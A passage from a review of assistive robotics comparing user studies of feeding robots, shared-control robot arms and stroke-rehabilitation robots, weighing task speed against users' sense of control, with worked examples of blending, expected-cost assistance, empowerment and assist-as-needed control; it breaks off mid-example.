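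Participants did not clearly prefer any version, and the differences between levels of autonomy were not statistically significant. They agreed that the least automatic version took more effort than the fully automatic robot they had used earlier in the session, but letting the robot make a single decision did not seem to reduce the effort. They tended to rate versions with errors lower. They would accept errors in bringing food to the mouth about 25% of the time, slightly less often than failed pick-ups. Nobody noticed the five-second delay. Eight more people with impairments watched videos of the same trials and responded similarly.

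A study in which ten people tried each version once could easily miss a real preference, so it is weak evidence that the level of autonomy doesn't matter. The comparison also favoured user control, because the researchers had tuned the system so that any choice the user made would succeed. The results still give reason to doubt that automating a step always helps the user. One participant wanted to control the speed himself but have the robot decide everything else after a single command.

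Participants' impairments seemed to matter more than the settings. The six with the most limited movement gave significantly higher scores on the autonomy questions than the four who could move more, and they found the robot more useful. One participant had his own robot arm with no automatic functions, and he said it took him about 45 minutes to bring himself one piece of fruit with it. A trial in the study took a minute and a half. Almost any automation is an improvement for someone in his position, but a person who can nearly feed herself will notice what the robot does badly.

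Participants rated a voice interface higher than a web page on a tablet when they ate alone, but rated the web page higher when a carer ate and talked with them. The results for speed were only trends. The faster robot seemed safer to people eating alone, while the slower one seemed safer during conversation, perhaps because people weren't watching the robot while they talked.

### Eating in company

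The 2023 interviews covered shared meals in more depth. Participants watched nine one-minute videos of a robot feeding someone at a family meal, on a date and at brunch with friends, including some in which things went wrong. The community researcher, who is paralysed from the neck down, helped to make the videos and led the interviews. Nanavati and colleagues drew eight design principles from the participants' answers.

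| Principle | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Subtlety | A button that nobody notices the user pressing |
| Control | The user, not the robot, chooses the next piece |
| Reliability | No food dropped on the user, and a backup if the robot fails |
| Customisation | Voice commands at a quiet table, an open mouth at a noisy one |
| Inclusivity | A signal that anyone who can eat is able to give |
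| Minimalism | No extra device to wear |
| Interactivity | Feeding a child, or letting a friend try the food |
| Integration | Wiping the face and changing plates as well as feeding |

None of these raises the number of bites delivered, and some would lower it. One participant often puts off asking his carer for a bite because it might interrupt the conversation, and sometimes barely eats. More bites would do him good, but only if the robot lets him keep talking. His case differs from the dinner example at the beginning in that he currently gives up the food rather than the conversation.

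The principles also conflict. Nobody wanted the arm to wait in front of their face, where it blocks the view of other people, not even those who can take food only from the front. But an arm that waits at the side may have trouble seeing the face, which makes it less reliable. WAFFLE detects its wearer's signals discreetly, but it needs glasses and a throat microphone, and one interviewee ruled out eye control if it meant putting on another device. Nanavati and colleagues suggest testing such conflicts with users. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) points to research on recognising the phases of a restaurant meal, which could let a robot help without disturbing the diners.

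The robot would not solve some problems, such as strangers staring, and one woman said she probably wouldn't want it if it drew more attention to her. The interviewees were judging videos, and none of them used robotic help with eating. Only two of the ten were women.

### Ten meals at home

The 2025 system let its six users eat meals they chose in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria. Each user controlled it from a phone or tablet, by touch, stylus, voice or a joystick held in the mouth. Nanavati and colleagues measured its usability with a standard questionnaire on which the average grade is C.

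| Person | Bites eaten | Typical time per bite | Successful pick-ups | Usability grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2 min 26 s | 79% | D |
| 2 | 24 | 1 min 10 s | 65% | C |
| 3 | 31 | 1 min | 69% | F |
| 4 | 30 | 1 min 10 s | 88% | A+ |
| 5 | 23 | 1 min 15 s | 79% | B+ |
| Community researcher | 14 | 1 min 41 s | 78% | A |

People without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds per bite. The third person had the best meal of the six by speed and food delivered, but he gave the system its lowest grade. He can sometimes feed himself, and his own technique already does much of what the robot does, though he thought the robot could help others. The community researcher ate the fewest bites and gave the system an A. He and the first person were the two slowest. Both controlled the robot with their mouths, by joystick and by voice, so they could not give it commands while chewing or talking. The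 first person also used an earlier, slower version of the software.

Users valued the robot mainly for reasons other than speed. They rated it above their carers on getting a bite when they wanted it, choosing what it would be, and feeling independent.

Next, the robot spent five days in the home of the community researcher, who ate two meals a day with it. He is 43, paralysed by an injury high in the neck, and spends alternate days in bed and in his wheelchair. The home stay was originally planned with his friend Tyler Schrenk, another community researcher, who had helped design the system but died some months earlier. The table, plate and light were different at nearly every meal.

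He mainly used a settings menu. The arm's movements all pass through three positions: above the plate, at rest with the food, and in front of the face. He could move any of them and try out the result at once. He shifted the resting position until the arm stayed well clear of his laptop, and adjusted the position in front of his face until the camera detected him reliably. When reflections on his forehead interfered with detection, he had a carer put a cap on him. On some days the light was so bad that he did not want the robot approaching his eyes by itself. Steering it by hand took many small commands, so he worked out a resting position from which turning one joint brought the fork to his mouth, and did the whole approach with a single button.

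Whatever settings he changed, the arm still approached him at eye level, and he wanted it lower. Belkhale and colleagues' comfort cost penalises this approach most, and their nondisabled participants also disliked it, so a planner using that cost might have brought the arm in lower.

The robot's own deliveries reached 80% success in six of the ten meals, and its own pick-ups did so in five. He finished the rest by hand and said of the pace, "It'll take me 3 times as long, but I'm not going to be frustrated." An occupational therapist judged that he had moved from needing a carer to feed him to needing one nearby.

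He had also set himself five goals, and he met three: eating while watching television, having dinner together with a carer, and feeding himself while a carer did other work. He could not eat breakfast or a snack while working, because he writes by dictation, which he can't do while chewing, and because he needed his eyes for the robot. By the end he thought food deserved his attention more than the work did. A reward that counted either bites or finished tasks would have had to change during that week.

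He also expected his carers to offer to feed him instead if setting up the robot took too long, and he thought that reasonable. The researchers' presence affected how he used the robot. He said that without them there, he would have left the plate out all day and taken a bite every half hour between tasks, so his everyday use may differ from what they observed. He had also helped to develop the system, so a newcomer might cope less well with its quirks.

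### Settings in place of a reward

*FEAST* takes adjustable settings further. Jenamani and colleagues first asked 21 people with a wide range of conditions, two of them community researchers, what they would want to change in a feeding robot. They collected 46 kinds of request, and people often wanted opposite things. One wanted the arm to move at full speed until just before it reached his head. Another has a breathing tube in the neck and has to eat slowly. When eating with others, one person wanted the robot to choose the bites, and another felt that pressing a switch and then waiting took away their control.

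A weighted sum that satisfied all these people would be hard to write, and the team didn't try. Instead, each of the robot's skills is a sequence of steps with named settings. Picking up a bite, for example, has a speed (low, medium or high), a waiting time before the robot carries on by itself (5 to 100 seconds), and a choice of whether to ask first. Users change settings by speaking or typing:

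1. A language model turns the request into changes to particular settings.
2. A program rejects any value outside the permitted range. The only steps a user can add are a pause, a wait for a gesture, and moving the arm out of the way.
3. A language model tells the user in plain words what has changed.

Users can also invent a signal by recording a few examples of a movement, along with counterexamples. The language model then writes a small program to recognise the movement.

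The user takes the place of an optimiser: she tries a behaviour, decides whether it is better, and changes it. A FEAST user could tell the robot to wait until she signals, without putting a number on each minute as the engineer in the dinner example had to. Like the rules that Shankar and colleagues drew from comments, the settings give the robot no score to exploit, and the effect of a bad setting is usually apparent at the next bite. However, she has to notice what is wrong and know what to ask for, and the system doesn't generalise from her choices to situations she hasn't met yet.

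Two community researchers, both co-authors of the paper, each ate three meals with the robot at home: one alone, one in front of the television and one with a companion. The first has multiple sclerosis and leans forward to take a bite. The second has a spinal cord injury and can barely move his head, so he needs the robot to place the food inside his mouth.

Both users customized the robot extensively. The first asked for food as fast as possible, deeper dips into the whipped cream, and a button instead of a nod to end a sip, because the robot registered leaning down to the straw as a nod. The second silenced the robot's voice and removed confirmation pages from the screen. For the meal with a companion, he signaled for a bite by holding his mouth open for a while, so that talking would not bring the fork. The first kept the ordinary open-mouth signal, which already required opening the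 mouth very wide. The companion's seat also mattered. The first user's companion sat on the far side of the robot, so the arm had to withdraw after every bite. The second user's companion sat across the table, and the second user sometimes forgot that the robot was there.

About 89% of pick-ups and 93% of deliveries succeeded. Researchers stepped in 18 times over the six meals, often because of a network fault or a damaged marker on the cup. Both users felt more in control than with their carers, and their mental workload was well below a published average. An occupational therapist who had not worked on the system then made up ten situations, adjusted the robot to each one, and preferred the adjusted version every time. Because the same therapist wrote the situations, chose the settings and judged the results, this mainly confirms that the settings do what the person setting them wants.

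A language model can turn a user's request into the wrong settings without breaking any safety rule. When the first user asked for the button to end only sips, the model applied it to the fork and napkin too. The checks passed because every value was within its range. The user found the mistake by asking the robot how a delivery ended, and needed several attempts to write a request precise enough to work. A user who had not asked would have encountered the wrong behaviour at the next bite.

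FEAST is also limited by the settings it offers. The first user wanted a lot of ranch dressing on the potato wedges and little on the chicken, but FEAST has only one setting for dipping, so it had to be changed between bites. By the team's own count, the system covers 36 of the 46 kinds of request, while two earlier systems cover 17 and 15. The same user found that writing a full set of requests for every new situation would be tiring, and suggested describing the situation and letting the robot propose a starting point. To do that well, the robot would have to learn from past choices, which would again raise questions about what it had really learned.

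Even the ranges for a robot's settings are a designer's guess. For the meal with a companion, the first user set the robot to wait 100 seconds before the next bite, then spent the meal watching the countdown while trying to follow the conversation. The user said they would set a much longer wait next time, but the range that Jenamani and colleagues give for such a wait, in the settings for picking up a bite, ends at 100 seconds.

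## Robot arms under shared control: task speed versus the user's control

A feeding robot does one job, so its designers can plan its movements in advance and let the user adjust them. A general-purpose arm on a wheelchair may have to pick up a cup, open a drawer or press a lift button, depending on what the user wants at the time, so the user usually steers it. Because steering is slow and tiring, researchers have built arms that help with it, and have found that people don't always prefer the help that saves the most time.

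### Six directions and a two-way joystick

A gripper can move along three axes (forward, sideways and up) and turn about each of them. An arm with seven joints has one more than it needs to put the gripper at any position and angle, so its elbow can swing while the gripper stays still. A computer normally works out the joint angles, but the user still has to command all six gripper movements.

An ordinary joystick has two axes. Some have a third, operated by twisting the stick, but many users lack the hand function to twist it. Manufacturers therefore divide the six directions into modes, and the user switches between them with a button. Suppose one mode moves the gripper forward and sideways, another moves it up and down, and a third tilts it. To pick up a cup that is low and to the left, the user steers the gripper forward and left, switches modes, lowers it, switches again, tilts it, and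 switches back to move it the last few centimetres.

Other controls carry even less information. With a single head switch, the user waits while a menu steps through the directions, then presses the switch when the right one comes up. Gaze gives a point on a flat image without depth, and the user also needs their eyes to watch the arm. Many people who have their own robot arms do not try to eat with them because it takes too much effort, according to interviews cited in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017).

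In shared control, the user's commands and the robot's own decisions jointly determine the movement. The simplest version blends the two:

movement = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

The blending weight α ranges from 0, where the user steers alone, to 1, where the robot does. Blending can go wrong even when both commands are sensible. If the user steers left around a vase and the robot steers right, the averaged command steers the arm into the vase. Most blending systems also give no help until they can predict the user's goal with some confidence. In Javdani and colleagues' feeding experiment, such a system took 29 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold and helped for only 31% of the time.

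### Two cups on a table

Javdani and colleagues avoid the wait by helping with several possible goals at once. The robot keeps a probability for each goal and repeats four steps up to 50 times a second:

1. It reads the user's joystick command.
2. It raises the probability of the goals that the command would serve well and lowers the others, using Bayes' rule.
3. For each goal, it calculates the remaining cost after each movement it could make, meaning the total cost of getting from there to the goal.
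4. It averages these costs, weighted by the probabilities, and makes the movement with the lowest average.

In symbols, the robot chooses the action a that minimises

expected remaining cost(a) = Σ P(g) × C(g, a)

where the sum runs over the possible goals g, P(g) is a goal's probability, and C(g, a) is the remaining cost if g is the real goal and the robot does a.

Suppose a red cup and a blue cup stand 40 cm ahead of the gripper, the red one 15 cm to the left and the blue one 15 cm to the right. The robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user wanting the red cup and 0.3 to the blue, and uses the remaining distance as the cost. The table compares possible movements of 10 cm.

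| Movement | Distance left to red (cm) | Distance left to blue (cm) | Expected distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the red cup | 32.7 | 35.8 | 0.7 × 32.7 + 0.3 × 35.8 = 33.6 |
| Straight at the blue cup | 35.8 | 32.7 | 34.9 |
| Straight ahead | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Ahead, ending 1.5 cm to the left | 33.0 | 34.3 | 33.4 |

The last movement is the best, although the differences are small. It brings the gripper much closer to both cups, whereas a system that waited for 80% confidence would not have moved.

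Once the gripper is halfway between the cups, no movement brings it closer to both. The pulls towards red and blue are now opposite and partly cancel, which leaves a pull towards red of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, where 1 is the strength if the robot were certain. At equal probabilities the pull would be zero. This method adds the robot's movement to the user's, so if she pushes the stick fully towards blue, the gripper still moves that way at 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 of full strength. Her push also changes the probabilities. If someone who wanted blue would be four times as likely to make that push as someone who wanted red, the odds of blue to red go from 0.3 : 0.7 to 1.2 : 0.7. The probability of blue rises to 0.63, so the robot then pulls towards blue too.

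The robot infers the goal only from the user's commands. If it also counted its own movement towards the red cup as evidence, each step would raise the probability of red, and the system would grow more confident in its initial guess without any new input from the user. Javdani and colleagues used a cost function slightly different from distance. The cost per moment is constant far from a target and shrinks close to it, so the help fades at the end and the user can make the final adjustment.

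### Assistance games

The two-cup problem is a small assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues set out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. The robot starts with probabilities over possible rewards and learns from what the person does. The two-cup problem has two possible rewards, one for reaching each cup.

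The general game allows behaviour that Javdani and colleagues leave out. A person who knows that the robot is learning might first swing the arm wide towards the blue cup to make her goal obvious. The robot might pause or ask a question when the answer would be worth the delay. Javdani and colleagues assume that the user picks her commands as if the robot were not helping, and that she never changes her goal. They also calculate as if all uncertainty would vanish at the next moment. This makes the calculation fast enough to run while the arm moves, but the robot never acts to find out what she wants. They consider this acceptable because the user gives commands continuously, and because earlier research suggests that constant questions frustrate people.

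A more important limit here is that both versions can learn only a reward that is among the robot's candidates. If every candidate is for reaching a particular cup as efficiently as possible, the robot cannot learn from joystick commands that the user would rather take longer and steer herself. When she pushes against the robot's help, the method treats this as evidence about which cup she wants.

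### Faster, easier and no more satisfying

*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, first described a three-week trial of a robot arm with ten people who had spinal cord injuries. On average, they were 41 years old and had been injured nearly 17 years earlier. Researchers randomly assigned them to one of two ways of controlling the same arm. One group clicked on an object in a picture from the gripper's camera, and the arm fetched it. The other group commanded each direction of movement themselves. Both groups practised for one to two hours a week with six everyday objects on two shelves, one at kitchen-counter height and one near the floor.

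At the end they filled in a questionnaire about what the arm did for their lives, scored from −3 to 3.

| Part of the questionnaire | Arm fetched the object | User steered |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 | 2.18 |
| Adaptability | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Self-esteem | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Average | 2.00 | 2.19 |

The group with the automatic arm worked faster and with fewer clicks, but was no more satisfied. The 0.19 difference in satisfaction is too small to show that people preferred steering, since scores within the automatic group varied by much more than that and nobody tried both versions. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), a later journal article, adds that the two groups took about the same time by the end of the trial because those who steered had improved with practice, though the automatic arm still took much less effort. A one-afternoon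 test would have missed the steering group's improvement and overstated the time that automation saves.

Among people with the automatic arm, those who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90), while among those who steered, the correlation was only −0.30. Figures from such small groups are uncertain, but they suggest that people forgive their own slowness more readily than a machine's. According to the fitted lines, the two groups were equally satisfied only when the automatic arm performed near its best.

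Javdani and colleagues found a clearer conflict between speed and control in a simple task. Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to steer an arm to a canteen, a block and a cup, once with blending and once with the expected-cost method. The expected-cost method was significantly faster and needed less joystick movement, and participants noticed that it was quicker. They still felt significantly less in control with it, and one disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". Participants leaned towards blending, rating their preference 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the expected-cost method), but this was not statistically significant.

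The recordings help explain the split in preferences. Some users who liked the expected-cost method let the robot do most of the task and nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, sometimes opposing motions it would have made even if it had known their goal. They wanted to reach the same object in a different way, and the cost function had no term for that preference.

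In a harder task, the preference was reversed. Twenty-three nondisabled people, aged 19 to 59, used a joystick with three modes to line up a fork over one of three bites of food. They tried direct steering, blending, the expected-cost method and full autonomy. They felt less in control the more the robot did, and the difference was significant between every pair of methods. Yet they liked the expected-cost method significantly more than blending, and it succeeded more often than blending or direct steering. The difficult part was turning the fork to point downwards at the start, when the blending system gave no help because it hadn't yet identified which bite the person wanted. Eight of the 22 people in the analysis never had to switch modes with the expected-cost method.

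Full autonomy was the fastest, but people tended to rank it below direct steering. This is weaker evidence for the value of control than it looks, because the autonomous robot chose the bite itself. One participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". An autonomous robot that asked which bite people wanted might have ranked higher. Autonomy was also no more accurate than the expected-cost method, apparently because some people using that method corrected small errors in the cameras' estimates of where the food was. The method made these corrections difficult because the right spot was not among the robot's possible goals, so the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong one.

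The effect of difficulty also appears outside the laboratory. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a study in which people with quadriplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs) steered a mobile robot at home with electrical signals from their muscles. Help from the robot saved the most time on tasks that involved crossing several rooms and lining up with distant objects. When the user could see the object close up, steering without help was sometimes just as quick. By the last day, a cup task took less time with help than without it, with similar workload and higher usability ratings. In this case the gain in speed did not reduce satisfaction, though the study's ratings covered usability and workload, which can improve while a person feels less in control.

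### Letting the user set the share

If people want different amounts of help, one solution is to let them choose. *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016) describes a study in which users optimised the help themselves, without a predefined objective. Seventeen people, four of them with spinal cord injuries high in the neck, steered an arm to objects and asked for more or less help between attempts.

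The robot's share of the movement, α, depended on its confidence about the goal. This confidence rose as the gripper came closer to the goal and as the user's commands agreed with the robot's. Three numbers defined the relationship between confidence and α: the confidence at which help began, the confidence at which it reached its maximum, and the maximum itself. If these are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6, a confidence of 0.55 is halfway between the first two, so the robot's share is half of 0.6, or 0.3. An operator translated the words "more", "less", "little more" and "little less" into changes in these numbers, usually of 0.1 at first.

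The designer has to guess how to translate a user's request into settings. In the study's list, "less" lowered the robot's maximum share, raised the confidence needed to reach it, and lowered the confidence at which help began. In the example, help would now begin at a confidence of 0.2 and reach its maximum share of 0.5 at a confidence of 0.9. The robot's share at a confidence of 0.55 falls from 0.30 to 0.25, but at a confidence of 0.3 it rises from 0 to about 0.07. Someone who asked for less help would therefore get slightly more of it at the start of the movement.

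All 17 people reached a setting they were happy with, in 10 minutes on average and 15 at most. In seven of the 34 rounds of adjustment, the chosen setting was clearly slower than the highest level of help, which they had already tried, and in 14 it required more mode switches. So speed and effort were often only part of what people wanted.

When participants adjusted the help again for a second task, those with spinal cord injuries tended to ask for more and the uninjured ones for less, even though the uninjured people then did worse. Both changes were statistically significant. Four people is a very small sample, but a team that had tested only uninjured participants would have concluded that users want less help as they gain experience. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) compares the same two populations, with eight injured and 12 uninjured people driving an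 arm through three commercial interfaces. The study aimed to find measures of a person's steering that a robot could use to determine when to step in, and to check whether the robot needs data from each individual.

Gopinath and colleagues also report that the injured group took significantly longer than the uninjured group with direct steering, but not at the chosen settings. The groups may still have differed, since a sizeable gap could easily go undetected with four people in one group.

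Collier and colleagues let their 24 participants adjust α with a dial before and during each attempt. In two-thirds of the 192 recorded attempts, participants kept one setting throughout. The average setting was close to 0.5 in 54% of attempts, near full autonomy in 20%, and at direct steering in 5%. The dial always started at 0.5, which may have drawn people to that setting, and the researchers suspect that many were too busy steering to turn it during an attempt. Adjusting it while steering would be even harder for a user who operates the arm with a single switch. In Gopinath and colleagues' study, people adjusted the level of help only between attempts, which seems easier.

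### Measuring the feeling of control

A robot could also adjust its help automatically if it could measure the user's sense of agency while she steers. Collier and colleagues propose measuring this by the angle between the direction the user commands and the direction the arm moves. For example, if she pushes forward, the robot would go 60 degrees to the left, and both count equally, the arm moves 30 degrees off her command. In the experiment, users tended to rate their control lower when the angle was larger. This fits a theory in psychology that people feel in control when an action has the result they expected.

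The angle would be a flawed reward on its own because it is always zero when the robot gives no help. A designer would have to choose how to weigh it against speed or effort. A user whose hand shakes may also want the arm to depart from her literal command. Collier and colleagues offer the angle as a proxy for only one part of the sense of agency. They also note that in some attempts with a high level of help, people took a nearly direct path and still rated their control above neutral, so a direct path and a sense of control are sometimes compatible.

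Recent work on wheelchairs suggests where task speed and the user's control might be compatible. *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) compares driving without support to two assisted modes. In the first, the system kept intervening to reduce the variation in the user's movements, and in the second it left the natural variation alone. People's sense of agency was significantly lower in the first mode, while in the second it was comparable to driving without support. The study suggests correcting only the parts of a movement that matter for the task. For example, a system might keep the wheelchair centred as it passes through a narrow doorway but ignore a curved approach.

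In that study, each person's reference path came from their own driving, which may have made the strict mode feel less intrusive. Using the same path for everybody would probably have caused a larger loss of agency.

### Learning from signals of success and error

The methods so far assume that the robot can interpret the user's commands and list her possible goals. Neither is easy with gaze, muscle signals or brain signals. A webcam image of someone's eyes has no natural translation into joint movements, and people differ in how they look at things they want to use.

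*ASHA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) learns to translate the user's input into robot actions from a reward given when the user signals that the task succeeded. One signal per attempt is very little information for learning to control seven joints, so before working with the user, the robot practises on its own until it has a set of useful behaviours, such as pressing a switch or pulling a door. Online, it has to learn only which behaviour the user's input calls for.

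The system also learns from failed attempts. Suppose the user looks at the right-hand light switch, the arm presses the left one, and she signals an error. If the arm presses the right-hand switch on a later attempt at the same task and she signals success, the system can label the first recording of her eyes as a request for the right-hand switch. Both attempts then serve as training examples.

Twelve people used their gaze, captured by a webcam, to test the method on three simulated tasks: flipping light switches, opening a shelf door to reach an object, and turning a valve. It learned in under ten minutes of use to turn 128 gaze measurements into commands for seven joints, and it adapted to people who used their eyes differently. An earlier typing system, *X2T* (2021), used the same idea, counting a suggested word as an error whenever the user deleted it with the backspace key. Twelve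 people typed with their gaze, and one person tried it with a brain implant.

The user doesn't have to compare or describe movements, which should make this much less tiring than the 30 minutes of pairwise comparisons in Shankar and colleagues' study. The main objection is that rewarding success largely ignores how the robot achieved it. If the light comes on, the robot gets the same reward whether the arm moved smoothly, swung past the user's face or left her feeling she had no part in it. She could signal an error to penalize a success that frightened her, but the system would then learn that she had wanted a different switch.

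Errors in the signal are another problem, particularly if it comes from the brain. In one of the studies of brain responses to robot mistakes, the detector was right 87% of the time. If an interface already works in 90 of 100 attempts, a detector with that accuracy would catch about nine of the ten failures but also flag about 12 of the successes, so more than half of its error signals would be false. The signal becomes more misleading as the interface improves, unless the system accounts for the detector's error rate. The learning also depends on making mistakes, which are harmless in simulation but can cause harm when a real arm is reaching for a hot drink.

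### Empowerment: keeping options open

Another approach drops the user's goal from the objective altogether. Empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed that a robot should assist by raising the empowerment of the person it works with. For a given state s, it is

empowerment(s) = max I(actions; outcome)

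where I is the mutual information between the person's next few actions and the state they lead to, measured in bits, and the maximum is over all the ways she could choose those actions. If every action has a predictable result, this is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can bring about. When the gripper is free to reach any of eight objects, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the arm gets stuck behind a box and she can reach only two, she has 1 bit. A robot that maximises empowerment would free the arm, and it wouldn't need to know which object she was after.

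Computing the exact quantity for continuous movement is too slow for an assistant that has to respond immediately, so Du and colleagues simulate random sequences of actions and measure how widely the resulting states are spread. They first tested the idea with simulated people in a grid with movable blocks. Assistance based on guessing the goal could make matters worse there when the guess was wrong or the real goal was not among the candidates. They then had people land a simulated spacecraft, and people succeeded more often when a computer assisted with the controls. The experiments did not involve a robot arm.

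The main objection to maximising only empowerment is that the robot would resist the user's attempt to get a drink. With the gripper halfway between the two cups, she can reach either one, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. Once the gripper has closed around the red cup, she cannot reach the blue one for the next few moments, so her empowerment falls to zero. The robot would therefore keep the gripper in the middle.

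Du and colleagues combine empowerment with an ordinary task reward. This deals with the case above, but the designer again has to guess how to weight the two rewards. Suppose grasping a cup earns 1 point once, and every time step with both cups in reach earns c points. Hovering for 20 time steps earns 20c, which is more than the grasp earns if c is above 0.05.

Empowerment also counts every outcome as equally valuable. A cup at the edge of a table can stand or fall, so it offers more outcomes than one in the middle, though few people would want it to fall. People also usually share their homes, and *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) shows in simulated grid worlds that an assistant that raises one person's empowerment can reduce what someone else in the same space can do.

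A user's influence over a robot can differ from her sense of control. Participants in Javdani and colleagues' study could reach every object faster with the expected-cost method but felt less in control. Some of the older adults who tried Wang and colleagues' washing robot believed they had changed its force when it had not responded to them. A measure of empowerment would correctly show no influence in that case, so empowerment may be better suited to protecting a user's real options than to making her feel in charge.

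### Three summers with Henry Evans

Most evidence on what people want from a shared-control arm comes from sessions of an hour or two. Ranganeni (2024), in *Developing Accessible Teleoperation Interfaces for Assistive Robots with Stakeholders*, describes a much longer trial at the home of Henry Evans, the man who used a robot to play with his granddaughter. Since a stroke-like attack in 2002, Evans has been unable to speak or to move anything below the neck except his left thumb. He moves a computer cursor with a head tracker and clicks with a mouse taped to his hand.

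The robot, a Stretch, stayed with him and his wife Jane for 11 weeks over three summers. An occupational therapist worked with the couple throughout to find out what he wanted to do. By the third summer, he could rearrange the control screen himself, choosing which buttons and camera views to show. He made a different screen for almost every kind of task.

| Situation | What he chose |
|---|---|
| Passing his wife a jar of jam in the kitchen while he was in the bedroom | Clicked on a map to have the robot drive itself over the long distance, then steered the last part and the arm himself |
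| Playing at his granddaughter's house while he was at home | Full control, with all three camera views |
| Working with the robot right beside him | Only the arm buttons and the view from the gripper |
| Scratching an itch on his head | Could record positions and movements and play them back |

No single value of α would describe these choices. He gave up control on a long drive, where steering takes many clicks and the robot's route hardly matters, and kept it around a three-year-old. Yang and colleagues found the same tendency in their survey of students and other young adults, who valued their own control more in riskier tasks, such as a robot making a snack for a child with allergies. In their review, Nanavati and colleagues cite similar results for robots that guide blind people, whose users preferred less robot autonomy in less controlled places such as outdoors. They also note that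 most studies of assistive robots test only one level of autonomy and so cannot detect such differences.

Safety is probably only part of the reason for his choice. He and his granddaughter decorated a box, bowled and ran a relay race, with a tablet on the robot's arm showing his face. An autonomous robot might have bowled better, but then he would not have been playing with her. Playing for himself also mattered in card games. He used to share a hand with a partner, until the team built him a rotating card holder that he could turn with the robot's arm. Another player still had to put down his cards, but he chose them, and he beat his family and friends at poker.

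The therapist and an engineer fitted a large paddle to a light switch so that the arm did not have to be precise. This non-robotic help made steering easier while leaving all of it to the user.

Jane Evans wanted to use the robot too. Henry's rule is that no device will be used regularly unless it makes the carer's life much easier. The team built Jane a phone version, and she had the robot drive itself to the bedroom, then steered its arm to press the buttons on the remote control for Henry's electric bed. She wanted to be able to lower his head if he fell asleep while she was out. He might well be glad of this, but the robot would be acting on his body at her command. An objective written for "the user" would have to specify whether that meant Henry or Jane.

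The trial is limited evidence because it involved only one man, who helped to design the interface, and an engineer and a therapist were in the house to fix problems. The published account describes what he did with the robot but not how long it took, so it can't show how much speed he gave up for control. Ranganeni also asked five other people with motor impairments to arrange the screen for one task, picking up a bottle of juice from the floor and putting it on a table. Each made a different layout. Some wanted all the buttons in one place, and others wanted the arm and gripper buttons apart to avoid mixing them up.

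## Rehabilitation robots: performance in training versus recovery

Someone who steers a robot arm to pick up a bottle of juice wants the juice, and help that brings it sooner usually does her some good. In rehabilitation, the movement itself is the treatment. People who have lost movement after a stroke regain some of it by practising, so a machine that makes the practice easy may remove the part that helps. (An exoskeleton for everyday walking has the opposite aim, since its wearer wants to do less work.)

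A common task metric for rehabilitation robots is tracking error, the gap between the limb's actual and intended paths. A stiff robot can keep this error near zero by moving the limb for the patient. If she finds the session comfortable, neither the error nor her rating would show that she did almost nothing.

### Slacking

Researchers call it slacking when a patient reduces her effort because the robot gives more help than she needs. This seems to be largely automatic. *Review on Patient-Cooperative Control Strategies for Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* attributes it to how people control movement, since they learn to supply only as much force as the task requires. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke*, a review of computer models, describes an account in which people adjust each attempt to keep a combination of error and effort low. If a robot already keeps the error low, the patient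 can lower that combination further by reducing effort.

*Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* describes an experiment in which people with stroke made reaching movements while a robot estimated their weakness from their tracking errors and supplied the missing force. The patients let the robot do most of the lifting. Engineers then programmed it to reduce its force whenever the error was small, and the patients worked harder with only a small increase in tracking error. The first version would have seemed better to an engineer who looked only at tracking error.

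Slacking is hard to spot for the same reason. Kim, Moon and Choi (2026) point out in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy* that, in the usual design, the tracking error determines how much the robot helps. When the patient's effort drops, the robot makes up the difference and the error stays small. Their controller has separate settings for the robot's help and its response to the patient's own force, and its cost function penalises help as well as error.

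*A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites a study in which patients who were estimated to slack more gained less on the Fugl-Meyer Assessment, a standard test of how well someone can move after a stroke. This is only a correlation, and people with worse brain damage might both rely on the robot more and recover less. The paper also cites evidence that purely passive movement, in which the robot does everything, brings no appreciable improvement.

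### The forgetting factor

Assist-as-needed control aims to give a patient only the help she needs to complete a movement. Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, derived a version of it from a model of how people learn. On each repetition, the patient's force depends on her force and her error in the previous one, and the robot's force follows the same pattern:

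patient's next force = p × patient's force + g × error

robot's next force = r × robot's force + g × error

The forgetting factors p and r lie between 0 and 1. With p at 0.8, a patient who made no errors would use 80% of her current force on the next repetition and 64% on the one after, so the formula includes slacking. The gain g determines how much an error raises the force. It can differ between patient and robot, but the two gains are almost equal in Emken and colleagues' average values.

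The forces settle when the amount lost to forgetting equals the amount added by the error. For the patient, that means (1 − p) × force = g × error, and for the robot, (1 − r) × force = g × error. Both respond to the same error, so dividing one equation by the other gives

robot's force / patient's force = (1 − p) / (1 − r)

If p is 0.8 and r is 0.9, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, and the robot does two thirds of the work. If r is 0.6 instead, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, and the robot does one third.

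Suppose holding an arm at the right height takes 42 N, the arm sags 1 mm for each missing newton, and g is 0.4 N per millimetre.

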